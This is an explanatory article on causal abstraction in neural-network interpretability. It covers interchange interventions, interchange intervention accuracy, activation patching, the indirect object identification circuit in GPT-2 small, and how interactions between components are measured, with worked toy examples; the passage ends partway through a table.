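# Do causal abstraction explanations of neural networks stay faithful when components interact?

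## What is a causal abstraction of a neural network, and how is it tested?

A causal abstraction of a neural network is a causal model with a handful of variables that a person can follow, which explains how the much larger network produces its outputs. The model might be an algorithm such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". The algorithm must give the same answers as the network, and the network must also contain parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps, so that overwriting one of those parts changes the network's answer in the same way that overwriting the corresponding step changes the algorithm's. Researchers test this by overwriting both and comparing the resulting answers.

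Causal abstraction of neural networks is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Anyone with a network's weights can trace each multiplication, but people lack a description simple enough to reason with and some assurance that it is true of the network. The theory for this came from outside the field. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) defined several relations that can hold between a detailed causal model and a coarse one. They remarked that the subject bears on explainable AI, where the only available causal model is often too complicated for humans to understand. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. The Stanford AI Lab dates an early version of their analysis to 2020, in work on how language models handle entailment and negation.

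A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) described a testing procedure in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Researchers propose a causal model, search for the places in the network that might represent its variables, then intervene on those places to see whether they behave as the variables should. The paper applied this procedure to two networks trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier built on the language model BERT scored 88% and partially realised the causal structure of the logic behind the dataset, while a simpler network scored 46% and showed no such structure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) published the general theory in a journal as *Causal Abstraction*, and the definitions below mostly follow that version.

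### Two causal models and a translation between them

A causal model consists of variables, a range of values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of others. A trained neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are its inputs, its outputs and its activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce while processing an input. A neuron's mechanism is typically a weighted sum of incoming values, followed by a fixed function. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so that the variable keeps the same value whatever the input, and everything downstream is recomputed from that value. Researchers can intervene on a network exactly and as often as they like, whereas interventions on weather, brains or economies are crude at best.

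The high-level model is a causal model of the same kind with far fewer variables. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a network that adds three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. One high-level model computes an intermediate sum S = x + y, keeps a copy w = z, and outputs S + w. Another could add y and z first. Both give the right total for every input, so the network's outputs alone can't distinguish between them.

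An alignment ties the high-level model to the network by sorting the network's components into non-overlapping groups. There is one group for each high-level variable and another, possibly empty, for components that belong to no variable. The alignment also translates activations into values for each variable, so that a certain pattern of activity at a location L₁ means "S is 9". For intermediate variables, this translation can be built automatically by running both models on each input and assigning the activations the value that the high-level variable has on that input. If two inputs produce identical activations at L₁ but different values of S, no translation exists and the explanation fails without further testing.

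Requiring separate groups excludes some cases. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples where no such grouping exists but a looser relation, also due to Beckers and Halpern, still holds. In neural networks, a variable may occupy a learned subspace of a layer's activations, spread over many neurons. The 2025 theory covers this case by changing the coordinates used to describe the activations before forming the groups.

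Given an alignment, one can translate a complete state of the network into a state of the high-level model, by a function τ, and an intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model, by a function ω. The high-level model H is a *constructive abstraction* of the network N if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

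Here $N_i$ is the network under the intervention, and Solve gives the values of all the variables after the model has run. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it, and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention, performing it on the high-level model, and running that model. The relation holds only if the two resulting states match in every case.

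The equation directly constrains only interventions that have a translation. These include joint interventions, which set several variables at once. They don't include interventions on unmapped components or on only part of a group, or, at least when one builds the translation by running inputs as above, interventions that set activations no input produces.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

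Only activations that some input produces have a translation, so researchers run the network on a source input, record an activation, and write it into the same location during a run on a base input. This is called an interchange intervention. In the adding network, suppose the hypothesis is that location L₁ carries S, and let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the high-level model on the source and note that S = 4 + 5 = 9.
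2. Run the high-level model on the base with S held at 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, where without the intervention it would have been 6. This is the prediction.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations at L₁.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite L₁ with the recorded activations, and let the remaining layers compute the output.

If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, and an output of 15, the full sum of the source, would suggest that L₁ also carries z. The test is therefore much more specific than checking whether L₁ affects the output. It also differs from *probing*, an older method that trains a small classifier to read a quantity off the activations. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, as Geiger and colleagues showed in 2021 by constructing such a network.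 Swapping that information would not change the output.

Networks of realistic size seldom pass every such test, so researchers report the share that they pass. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, defined this share, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), for a high-level variable V aligned with a group of components Π(V):

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbb{1}\Big[H_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = \kappa\big(N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\Big].$$

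X is the set of inputs, b is the base input, and s is the source input. $H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output on b when V takes the value it has on s, and $N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on b when Π(V) takes the value it has on s. The function κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, for instance by picking the option with the highest score. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

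The number of tests grows quickly. In the 2025 paper's toy task, each input is four symbols drawn from a set of three, and the high-level model has two intermediate variables. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 base–source pairs for each variable, and 531,441 combinations when both variables take values from separate sources. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample. The journal definition accordingly replaces the plain count with an average over a probability distribution of interventions, so the score depends on the choice of distribution.

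An imperfect match can also be graded by the largest discrepancy over all interventions, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) proposed in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. Geiger and colleagues contrast this measure with the average. A network that gives the wrong answer on one swap in a hundred scores 99% on IIA, but on the worst-case measure it does as badly as a network that fails every swap.

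### A network that is right on every input and still fails

The 2022 paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical AND, which outputs True only if both inputs are True. The high-level model copies the first input to an intermediate variable V₁ and the second to another, V₂, then outputs V₁ AND V₂. The network has two hidden neurons. With True as 1 and False as 0, neuron 1 computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and neuron 2 computes 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The network adds the two neurons, subtracts 1, and outputs True if the result is above zero. The alignment matches neuron 1 with V₁ and neuron 2 with V₂.

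| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum minus 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

All four answers are correct. With (False, True) as the base and (True, False) as the source, swapping V₁ makes it True in the high-level model. V₂ is already True, so the output should be True. In the network, the same swap changes neuron 1 to 0.45 and leaves neuron 2 at 0.50. The total is 0.95, which is below 1, so the network outputs False.

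Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so there are 32 tests for the two variables. The network passes 26 and fails six, three for each variable, so its IIA is 81.25%. In four of the failures the result is exactly zero, a tie that is counted as False. In the other two the result is on the wrong side of zero, as in the example above.

The weights show why. On the input (True, True), the first input's contribution to neuron 1 and the second input's contribution to neuron 2 add up to 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, which is not enough to pass the threshold. The network passes it only because each neuron also receives 0.05 from the other input. In the high-level model, V₁ depends on the first input alone, so the alignment reads both 0.50 and 0.45 at neuron 1 as "True", even though the difference can change the network's output. The high-level model therefore matches the network's behaviour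 perfectly but describes its mechanism wrongly, and only the interventions reveal the error.

According to the explanation, neuron 1 carries the first input, neuron 2 carries the second, and the network combines them by AND. This implies what should happen when one neuron changes while the other stays fixed, so a failure at the activations (0.45, 0.50) counts against the explanation even though no input produces that pair. The failure doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

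The 81.25% score also looks better than it is. The correct answer is False in 24 of the 32 tests, so a network that always output False would score 75%. The network passes two of the eight tests where the correct answer is True, and in both the base and the source are the same input, (True, True), so the swap changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the higher the IIA, the more justified one is in reasoning about the high-level model instead of the network. How justified one is depends on what a network without the claimed structure would score on the same tests.

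This mismatch is easy to repair. The same paper introduces a method that trains the network to match the high-level model's answers under intervention. After a single update, the network passes all 32 tests and still answers all four inputs correctly. But explaining a network that someone else has trained requires finding the structure it already has.

### Ablation and activation patching in language models

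Much of that work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, at each token's position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back into it. An attention layer has several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from those with high weight, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs, sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. The heads' outputs add up in the stream, but where a head attends depends on what earlier heads have added there.

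Ablating a component means removing its contribution to see how the output changes. Researchers disagree about what to put in its place. Setting the activation to zero is the crudest choice, since zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average level of activity. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeroing gave noisy results and instead used the component's average over a set of reference sentences, which removes what varies between those sentences but keeps what they share. Another option is to use the component's value from one other input, as in an interchange intervention. In support of this option, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that zeros and averages can both push a network into states far from any it enters in normal operation. An ablation can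 show that a network uses a component, but not how the network uses it.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. It usually starts from a clean prompt, on which the model gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some key detail. *Noising* runs the clean prompt with an activation from the corrupted run, to see whether the model loses the answer. *Denoising* runs the corrupted prompt with an activation from the clean run, to see whether the answer returns. The two methods can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows this with a component C that computes A AND B. Noising either A or B switches C off, so both appear important, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C computes A OR B, denoising either input switches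 C back on, so denoising identifies both. Noising either one alone has no effect, because the other keeps C on.

Some authors count ablations as patching. Patching often changes the network in exactly the same way as an interchange intervention. But patching as such measures how far the output moved, while an interchange intervention on an aligned component tests whether the output matches the answer the high-level model predicts.

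### The indirect object identification circuit

The most familiar test case for these methods is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which scores "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on the task using a different measure. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. *Duplicate Token Heads* act at the second "John", attend back to the first and signal the repetition. *Previous Token Heads* copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, and *Induction Heads* use this to produce the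 same signal. *S-Inhibition Heads* (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence and use the signal to turn the attention of the *Name Mover Heads* away from "John", so that these attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. *Negative Name Mover Heads* lower the score of the name they attend to, which makes the model less confident in its answer. *Backup Name Mover Heads* normally contribute little to the answer, but start copying the name when researchers ablate the Name Mover Heads.

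## Does interaction between components make an explanation unfaithful?

An explanation of a circuit can be faithful even when the circuit's components interact. The effect of ablating the Name Mover Heads, for example, depends on whether the Backup Name Mover Heads are still there. A high-level model can represent such an interaction because it can contain AND, XOR or any other function of its variables. Constructive abstraction requires only that the network and the high-level model respond alike to matching interventions, so a high-level model that reproduces the interaction explains it.

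### Interactions that the high-level model reproduces

In a network with two hidden units, P copies the first input bit, Q copies the second, and the network outputs 1 if P + Q is greater than 1.5. The high-level model outputs P AND Q. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), swapping either P or Q alone leaves the output at 0, but swapping both changes it to 1. The separate effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the joint effect is entirely interaction. The high-level model produces the same output for all three swaps. It also matches the network for every other base and source, because each unit holds exactly its own bit. In the faulty AND network with weights 0.45 and 0.05, each neuron also held a little of the other input.

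Geiger and colleagues use a stronger interaction as the worked example of their 2025 theory. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model computes whether each pair matches, then whether those two results agree. When both pairs match, changing either intermediate result alone flips the output to False, but changing both leaves it True. With True as 1 and False as 0, the separate effects add up to −2, while the joint effect is 0. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to implement this algorithm. They report checking in code that the network matches the algorithm exactly under every intervention that has a translation.

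An explanation can also be unfaithful without any interaction. Suppose location L₁ in an adding network carries x + y + z and the output copies that value. Every effect in this network is additive, but the claim that L₁ carries x + y is false. A single swap is enough to show this.

### When interaction does damage

Interaction can make an explanation unfaithful when the high-level model omits it, when it occurs between a mapped and an unmapped component, or when researchers built the explanation from effects they measured one at a time.

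An omission is the easiest of these to repair. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two hidden bits is 1, and someone describes it as adding the bits. If no input sets both bits to 1, the description is right on every input: (0, 0) gives 0, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1. These three inputs allow 18 tests with a single swap, nine for each bit, and the description passes 16. It fails the two in which the swap combines a 1 from one input with a 1 from another, because the network outputs 1 but the sum is 2. Replacing addition with OR fixes the explanation without changing the alignment.

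An interaction with an unmapped component is harder to notice. Suppose the network outputs P AND G, the high-level model says that the output equals P, and the alignment assigns G to no variable. If G is 1 on every input in the dataset, the high-level model passes every test in the definition, because none of them intervenes on G. It fails on any input where P is 1 and G is 0. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) relates the omission of variables to an older question in the philosophy of science about how reliably a cause produces its effect when relevant background conditions are ignored. In this network, P is a reliable cause only while G stays 1, and discovering this requires new inputs or an intervention on G.

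Measuring components one at a time can miss them altogether. Let hidden units A, B and C all copy a single input bit x, and let the output be whichever value at least two of them hold. A researcher swaps each unit in turn, sees no change in the output, and concludes that the network computes its output without A, B or C. As a high-level model, this hypothesis has variables for x, A, B and C, and an output that equals x whatever the other three are. There are two possible inputs and therefore four base–source pairs, so one can count all the tests:

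| Units swapped | Sources | Tests | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Two | The same for both | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Two | One for each | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| All three | The same for all | 4 | 2 | 50% |

If A and B come from a source with the other bit, they outvote C and the output flips, while the hypothesis predicts no change. The 50% is more damning than it looks. In half the pairs the source equals the base, so the swap changes nothing and the test is a free pass. The hypothesis fails every test in which the source differs. Separate sources raise the score to 75%, because A and B then receive the same new bit only a quarter of the time. (So two people could both report "joint IIA" for this network and disagree by 25 points.)

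The result also depends on how the researcher states the hypothesis. If they had assigned A, B and C to no variable, "the output equals x" would be an exact constructive abstraction of the network, because interventions on A, B or C would have no counterpart in the hypothesis. It would correctly describe what the network does with its input. It would be an additional claim to say that the three units play no part, and testing that claim requires intervening on them, including jointly.

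### What the theory requires of joint interventions

In 2021 Geiger and colleagues proved a result about high-level models with one intermediate variable, matched to one location in the network. Such a model is a constructive abstraction of the network if both give the same output after the interchange intervention for every ordered pair of inputs in the dataset. The guarantee covers only those inputs. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues noted that an abstraction that holds on training data may not hold on test data.

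For the adding network, with its two intermediate variables S and w, the 2021 paper argues informally that swapping each of them separately is enough, on the grounds that no other interventions remain to be tested. But one can also set S and w together. The 2023 paper is stricter: a single source input restricts the analysis to high-level models with one intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues therefore extended the definition so that each variable can take its value from a source of its own. For variables V₁ to V_k, aligned with groups of components Π₁ to Π_k, the requirement on the output is

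$$H_{V_1 \leftarrow s_1,\dots,V_k \leftarrow s_k}(b) = \kappa\big(N_{\Pi_1 \leftarrow s_1,\dots,\Pi_k \leftarrow s_k}(b)\big)$$

for every base b and all sources s₁ to s_k. Single swaps are the case k = 1.

In the 2025 version, the way the alignment is built links constructive abstraction to interchange interventions. The alignment translates only activations that some input produces, so the interventions covered by the definition amount to ordinary inputs and interchange interventions. With two intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues explicitly include interchange interventions with two sources. So the theory does require joint interventions from several sources whenever the high-level model has several intermediate variables.

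Constructive abstraction also requires more than IIA measures. It compares the values of all the high-level variables after an intervention, while IIA compares only outputs. If the output is "yes" whenever some count is above zero, a high-level model can predict a count of 3 where the network holds 2 without lowering its IIA. A theorem in the 2023 paper relates IIA to approximate abstraction, but the printed statement uses the accuracy as the bound on the average error, so a perfect score would permit the largest possible error. The bound should be 1 minus the accuracy, and it applies to outputs.

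In some networks, the joint tests repeat the single ones. Suppose two variables sit side by side and the output depends on nothing else. Swapping the first variable from source s into base b leaves the second as it was in b. A joint swap that takes the first variable from s and the second from b produces the same state. The adding network that Geiger and colleagues wrote out in 2021 works this way, so their informal argument is sound for that network. So does the hand-built network for matching pairs, whose two variables take up all eight neurons of the first hidden layer. Its two-source tests put that layer only into states that the single-source tests had already reached.

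In the 2023 paper's version of that network, each variable instead occupies two of the eight neurons in the second hidden layer. The other four keep the values they had on the base, so a joint swap creates states that no single swap can. The majority network fails for the same reason, since C still holds the base's bit when A and B change. Single swaps are therefore enough when two parallel variables are the only routes from input to output, but a third variable or an unmapped route makes joint swaps necessary.

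In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) make joint interventions part of the definition of abstraction. They restate the theory in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, and describe an abstraction as a match between queries to the two models. For constructive abstraction, a query gives the outputs for any inputs and any values assigned by intervention to a set S of variables. Translating the inputs and the values for S and then running the high-level model must give the same result as running the network with the matching components set and then translating its outputs. The same general equation covers abstractions based on interchange interventions.

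Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, which requires each variable's mechanism to match separately, as well as the queries. This would matter to anyone who wants to read an AND in the high-level model as describing one particular piece of the network. They leave open how often typical examples meet this stricter condition.

### Separate variables or one merged variable

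If components interact strongly, researchers can treat them as a single variable instead of looking for separate roles. In the majority network, a variable M can stand for A, B and C together. The high-level model is then a chain in which x sets M and M sets the output, and it passes every swap of M.

A philosophical argument supports this choice, and Geiger and colleagues cite it when discussing how to merge the values of a variable. The argument is that a cause should be only as specific as its effect requires. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the bird pecks because the target is crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. By the same reasoning, A is too small a unit to count as the cause of the majority network's output, because the output would have been the same without A.

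Merging variables can make an explanation faithful but uninformative. Geiger and colleagues proved in 2023 that a high-level model is a constructive abstraction of a network exactly when one can build it from the network by three operations: leaving out variables, merging variables, and merging values of a variable. The first two are always allowed, so one could merge an entire hidden layer into a single variable, keep all its possible values, and get an explanation that passes every test but shows only that the hidden layer determines the output. Only merging values can fail, because the merged values must play the same role in the network.

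An example in the 2025 paper shows how this can go wrong. A network with three hidden units takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the larger. Y₁ holds x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative. Y₂ does the same for x₂ − x₁, and Y₃ holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half the sum of the three units. Geiger and colleagues leave out Y₃, merge Y₁ and Y₂, and reduce the merged variable to whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting high-level model outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ otherwise. They present each step as a constructive abstraction of the one before.

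The last step fails under a swap. Suppose the base is (1, 4) and the source is (5, 3). The variable is "yes" on the source, so after the swap the high-level model outputs the base's first number, 1. In the network, the source supplies Y₁ = 2 and Y₂ = 0, while Y₃ keeps the base's value of 5, so the output is 3.5. The yes-or-no variable omits the size of the difference, which the network uses to compute its output. The three units have additive effects on the output, whereas in the high-level model the effect of changing "yes" to "no" depends on x₁ and x₂, so here the explanation adds an interaction that the network lacks. Stopping one step earlier and using the pair (Y₁, Y₂) as the variable gives an exact abstraction, but it is hardly easier to read than the network.

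Merging also leaves the explanation with fewer predictions. With A, B and C as separate variables, there are seven sets of units that one can swap, and a high-level model that computes the majority correctly predicts the result for all of them. With M, there is only one. The merged explanation no longer shows that the network can lose any single unit without harm but not two, which an engineer would need to know before removing or editing a unit. Merging can also introduce circular dependence that the original algorithm lacks. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are out of order. When they merge the successive states of each position in the list into one variable, the resulting variables depend on one another in circles.

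The argument for separate variables depends on what makes parts modular. Geiger and colleagues use two conditions. Interventions on different parts must give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same part must override an earlier one. These conditions require that the parts can be set independently, but their effects need not add up. The two variables in the matching-pairs network meet both conditions even though changing either one reverses the effect of the other. Merging them would hide that one group of neurons handles the first pair and another handles the second. Strong interaction alone is therefore a poor reason to merge variables. A better reason to merge them in the majority network is that A, B and C all hold the same bit.

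Some apparent entanglement also disappears under a change of coordinates. In another example from the 2025 paper, a network computes AND from two neurons that hold the input bits after a 20-degree rotation, so each neuron mixes both bits. The network outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the neurons equals 2. Copying the first neuron's value from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) should produce a 1, but the sum is about 1.77 and the network outputs 0. Rotating the activations back before the swap and forward again afterward gives the right answer. Merging the two neurons would also have passed the tests, but it would have hidden the fact that the network represents its two inputs separately.

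## How is interaction between components measured?

In a network of three hidden units, one can list every swap and see where the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. A language model has too many components for that, so researchers usually score each component by how far patching it moves the output. The definitions behind these scores come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate variable. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked through these definitions for transformers and showed that the usual patching score already contains an interaction term.

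### Interaction from four runs

The measurement uses a clean input a, a corrupted input a′ and a component M. For the IOI task, a could be the sentence about Mary and John, and a′ the same sentence with three different names, so that no name repeats. Y(a) is the score on the clean input, for instance the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and M(a′) is the component's activation on the corrupted input. Y(a, M(a′)) is the score on the clean input after replacing M's activation with M(a′).

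Noising measures the *natural indirect effect* (NIE), and denoising measures the *pure indirect effect* (PIE):

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

Both compare the same two activations of the same component. They differ in what the rest of the network is processing at the time, which is the clean input for the NIE and the corrupted input for the PIE. If the component's effect doesn't depend on the rest, the two are equal. The difference between them is the interaction:

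$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a'), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}.$$

This measurement takes four runs: two ordinary ones and an interchange intervention in each direction. It doesn't need a joint intervention, because changing the input already changes everything except M. In a transformer, "the rest" means whatever else is in the residual stream at the point where M writes to it. For an attention head, that is the incoming stream plus the output of the other heads in its layer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this the *bypass*, and every component of a transformer has one. Later layers can respond to the combination of M's output and the bypass.

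The same four runs also split the total effect, Y(a) − Y(a′), into the sum of PIE, INT and a *pure direct effect*. The pure direct effect, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), is the effect of changing everything but M.

Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect holds the rest at a′, so it is the quantity called PIE here. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a later convention from epidemiology. The word "pure" is misleading, because the PIE depends on one state of the network as much as the NIE does. Swapping the labels of the clean and corrupted prompts turns the old NIE into the new PIE with its sign reversed and leaves INT unchanged.

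### AND, OR and a sum

Suppose the component and the rest of the network each carry a single number, 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean input. The table gives the output for each combination and the resulting effects.

| Output computes | Neither at 1 | Component only | Rest only | Both | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
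| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AND and OR rows quantify the contrast between noising and denoising described in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and INT is the difference between the two directions. Some months earlier, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to later work.

Researchers can also use the gap to classify connections. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER (a sum) if both do. If one search is less strict and so keeps more connections than the other, some ADDER connections are mislabelled as AND or OR.

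Most circuit searches use only noising, which gives each input of an OR a score of zero. According to Chen and colleagues, a search that removes connections one at a time still finds part of an OR, because removing one of two inputs changes nothing but makes the other necessary. Methods that use gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once find neither input.

Some interactions fit none of the three gates. XOR, for example, outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its PIE is 1, its NIE is −1 and its INT is −2, so the component raises the output in one state and lowers it in the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a medical example of such a reversal, a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and prevent it in older ones. The rule of Chen and colleagues would label XOR a sum, because both directions of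 patching change its output.

The sign of INT alone doesn't identify a gate either. A component might lower the output by 1 when the rest is at 0 and do nothing when the rest is at 1, because the rest cancels the damage. Its PIE is −1 and its NIE is 0, so INT is +1, the same as for AND. One has to read INT together with the PIE to distinguish this purely harmful component from the AND component, which is needed for the answer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore advise reporting INT as a separate measurement and warn against subtracting it and ranking components by what remains. Subtracting it would give the indispensable component in the AND row a score of zero.

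### Interaction as curvature

Networks rarely contain clean gates, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive a formula for the general case. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream, at the point where M writes to it, into the final score. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the corrupted and the clean input, and δ_B the change in the bypass. The four runs place the stream at the four corners of a parallelogram whose sides are δ_M and δ_B. The PIE is the change in Ψ along one side, and the NIE is the change along the opposite side. They can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M changes on the way across, and a second derivative measures exactly such a change of slope. Adding up these changes over the whole parallelogram gives

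$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\big\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\big\|.$$

Here P is the parallelogram, and $\bar{H}$ is the table of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over P. So interaction is the product of the two activation changes and the average curvature. For example, suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 0, Ψ(z) = z², the component adds 3 and the bypass adds 2. The four outputs are 0, 9, 4 and 25, so INT = 25 − 9 − 4 + 0 = 12. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, so the formula also gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

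INT is therefore zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change between the two inputs, or if their effects on the score are additive over the parallelogram. Additive effects needn't be linear. For example, INT is still zero if later layers square the component's contribution, cube that of the bypass and add the results. But a zero only shows that the four runs fit an additive pattern, not that the effects are additive throughout the parallelogram, because positive curvature in one part can cancel negative curvature in another.

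The size of INT also depends on the prompts. If both changes shrink by half in place, the bound falls to a quarter or less. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this to explain an earlier result by Jesse Vig and colleagues, who changed one pronoun in each prompt and found that the NIE and PIE of attention heads were nearly equal. INT may be low on such prompts because they are so similar, and the same components could interact strongly on prompts that differ more.

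The formula requires Ψ to be smooth. The standard operations in current language models are smooth, but a hard threshold, as in the gates above, has no second derivative where it jumps. The four-run definition applies whether or not Ψ is smooth.

### Interaction among several components

INT measures how a component interacts with the rest of the network as a whole, without identifying which parts are involved. To find those, one has to swap components together. Let Y(C) now stand for the score on the clean input after setting every component in the set C to its corrupted activation, so that Y(∅) is the ordinary clean score. For two components A and B,

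$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A,B\}) = \mathrm{NIE}(A) + \mathrm{NIE}(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B),$$

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\emptyset).$$

The last term is the *cross-interaction*. It equals the effect of patching A once B is already patched, minus the effect of patching A while B is intact. With three components, there is a cross-interaction for each pair and one for the trio:

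$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A,B,C\}) = \mathrm{NIE}(A) + \mathrm{NIE}(B) + \mathrm{NIE}(C) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,C) + \mathrm{xINT}(B,C) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B,C),$$

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{xINT}(A,B,C) = {} & Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A\}) - Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{C\}) \\ & + Y(\{A,B\}) + Y(\{A,C\}) + Y(\{B,C\}) - Y(\{A,B,C\}).\end{aligned}$$

The alternating signs follow the inclusion-exclusion rule, which finds the combined size of overlapping groups by adding their sizes, subtracting the overlaps, and adding back anything subtracted too many times. A theorem by Vaidvanathan and colleagues extends this pattern to any number of components.

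The majority network shows why a three-way interaction term is necessary. Let A, B and C all be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The output stays at 1 after any single swap and falls to 0 after any two, so each NIE is 0 and each pair has a cross-interaction of 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. The three pairwise terms add up to 3, but swapping all three units lowers the output by only 1. The three-way term, 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2, accounts for the difference. Someone who measured only the single and pairwise effects would predict a drop of 3 instead of 1.

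Cross-interaction and INT have opposite signs for the same gate because they subtract in opposite orders. INT is the effect of A with the rest clean minus its effect with the rest corrupted, and cross-interaction is the reverse. If the output is just A AND B, the INT of A is +1 and the cross-interaction is −1. For OR, INT is −1 and cross-interaction is +1.

However, a negative cross-interaction doesn't establish an AND. If A copies the input, B copies A, and the output copies B, then patching A, B, or both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. Yet every step is linear, and INT is zero for both units. The cross-interaction is negative because B passes on the effect of A, so adding their separate effects counts the same effect twice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* groups such serial dependence with AND gates. Measuring INT can distinguish the two, as can *path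 patching*, in which a swapped activation reaches only one chosen later component.

The theorem is an identity that holds for any network, so it can't predict the result of a joint swap that nobody has run. For k components there are 2^k − k − 1 cross-interactions. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 325 pairwise interactions and more than 67 million in total. Interactions also affect the common practice of testing a circuit by patching every component outside it at once, because the joint effect can be large even if each component's NIE is near zero.

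### Interaction depends on the output scale

Whether two components interact depends on what Y measures. Suppose a model's logit for the right answer is 3 higher than its logit for the only alternative. Swapping either component alone lowers this margin by 2, and swapping both lowers it by 4. The table shows these swaps on three scales, assuming the probabilities of the two answers sum to 1.

| Scale | No swap | Either swap | Both swaps | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Cross-interaction |
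|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
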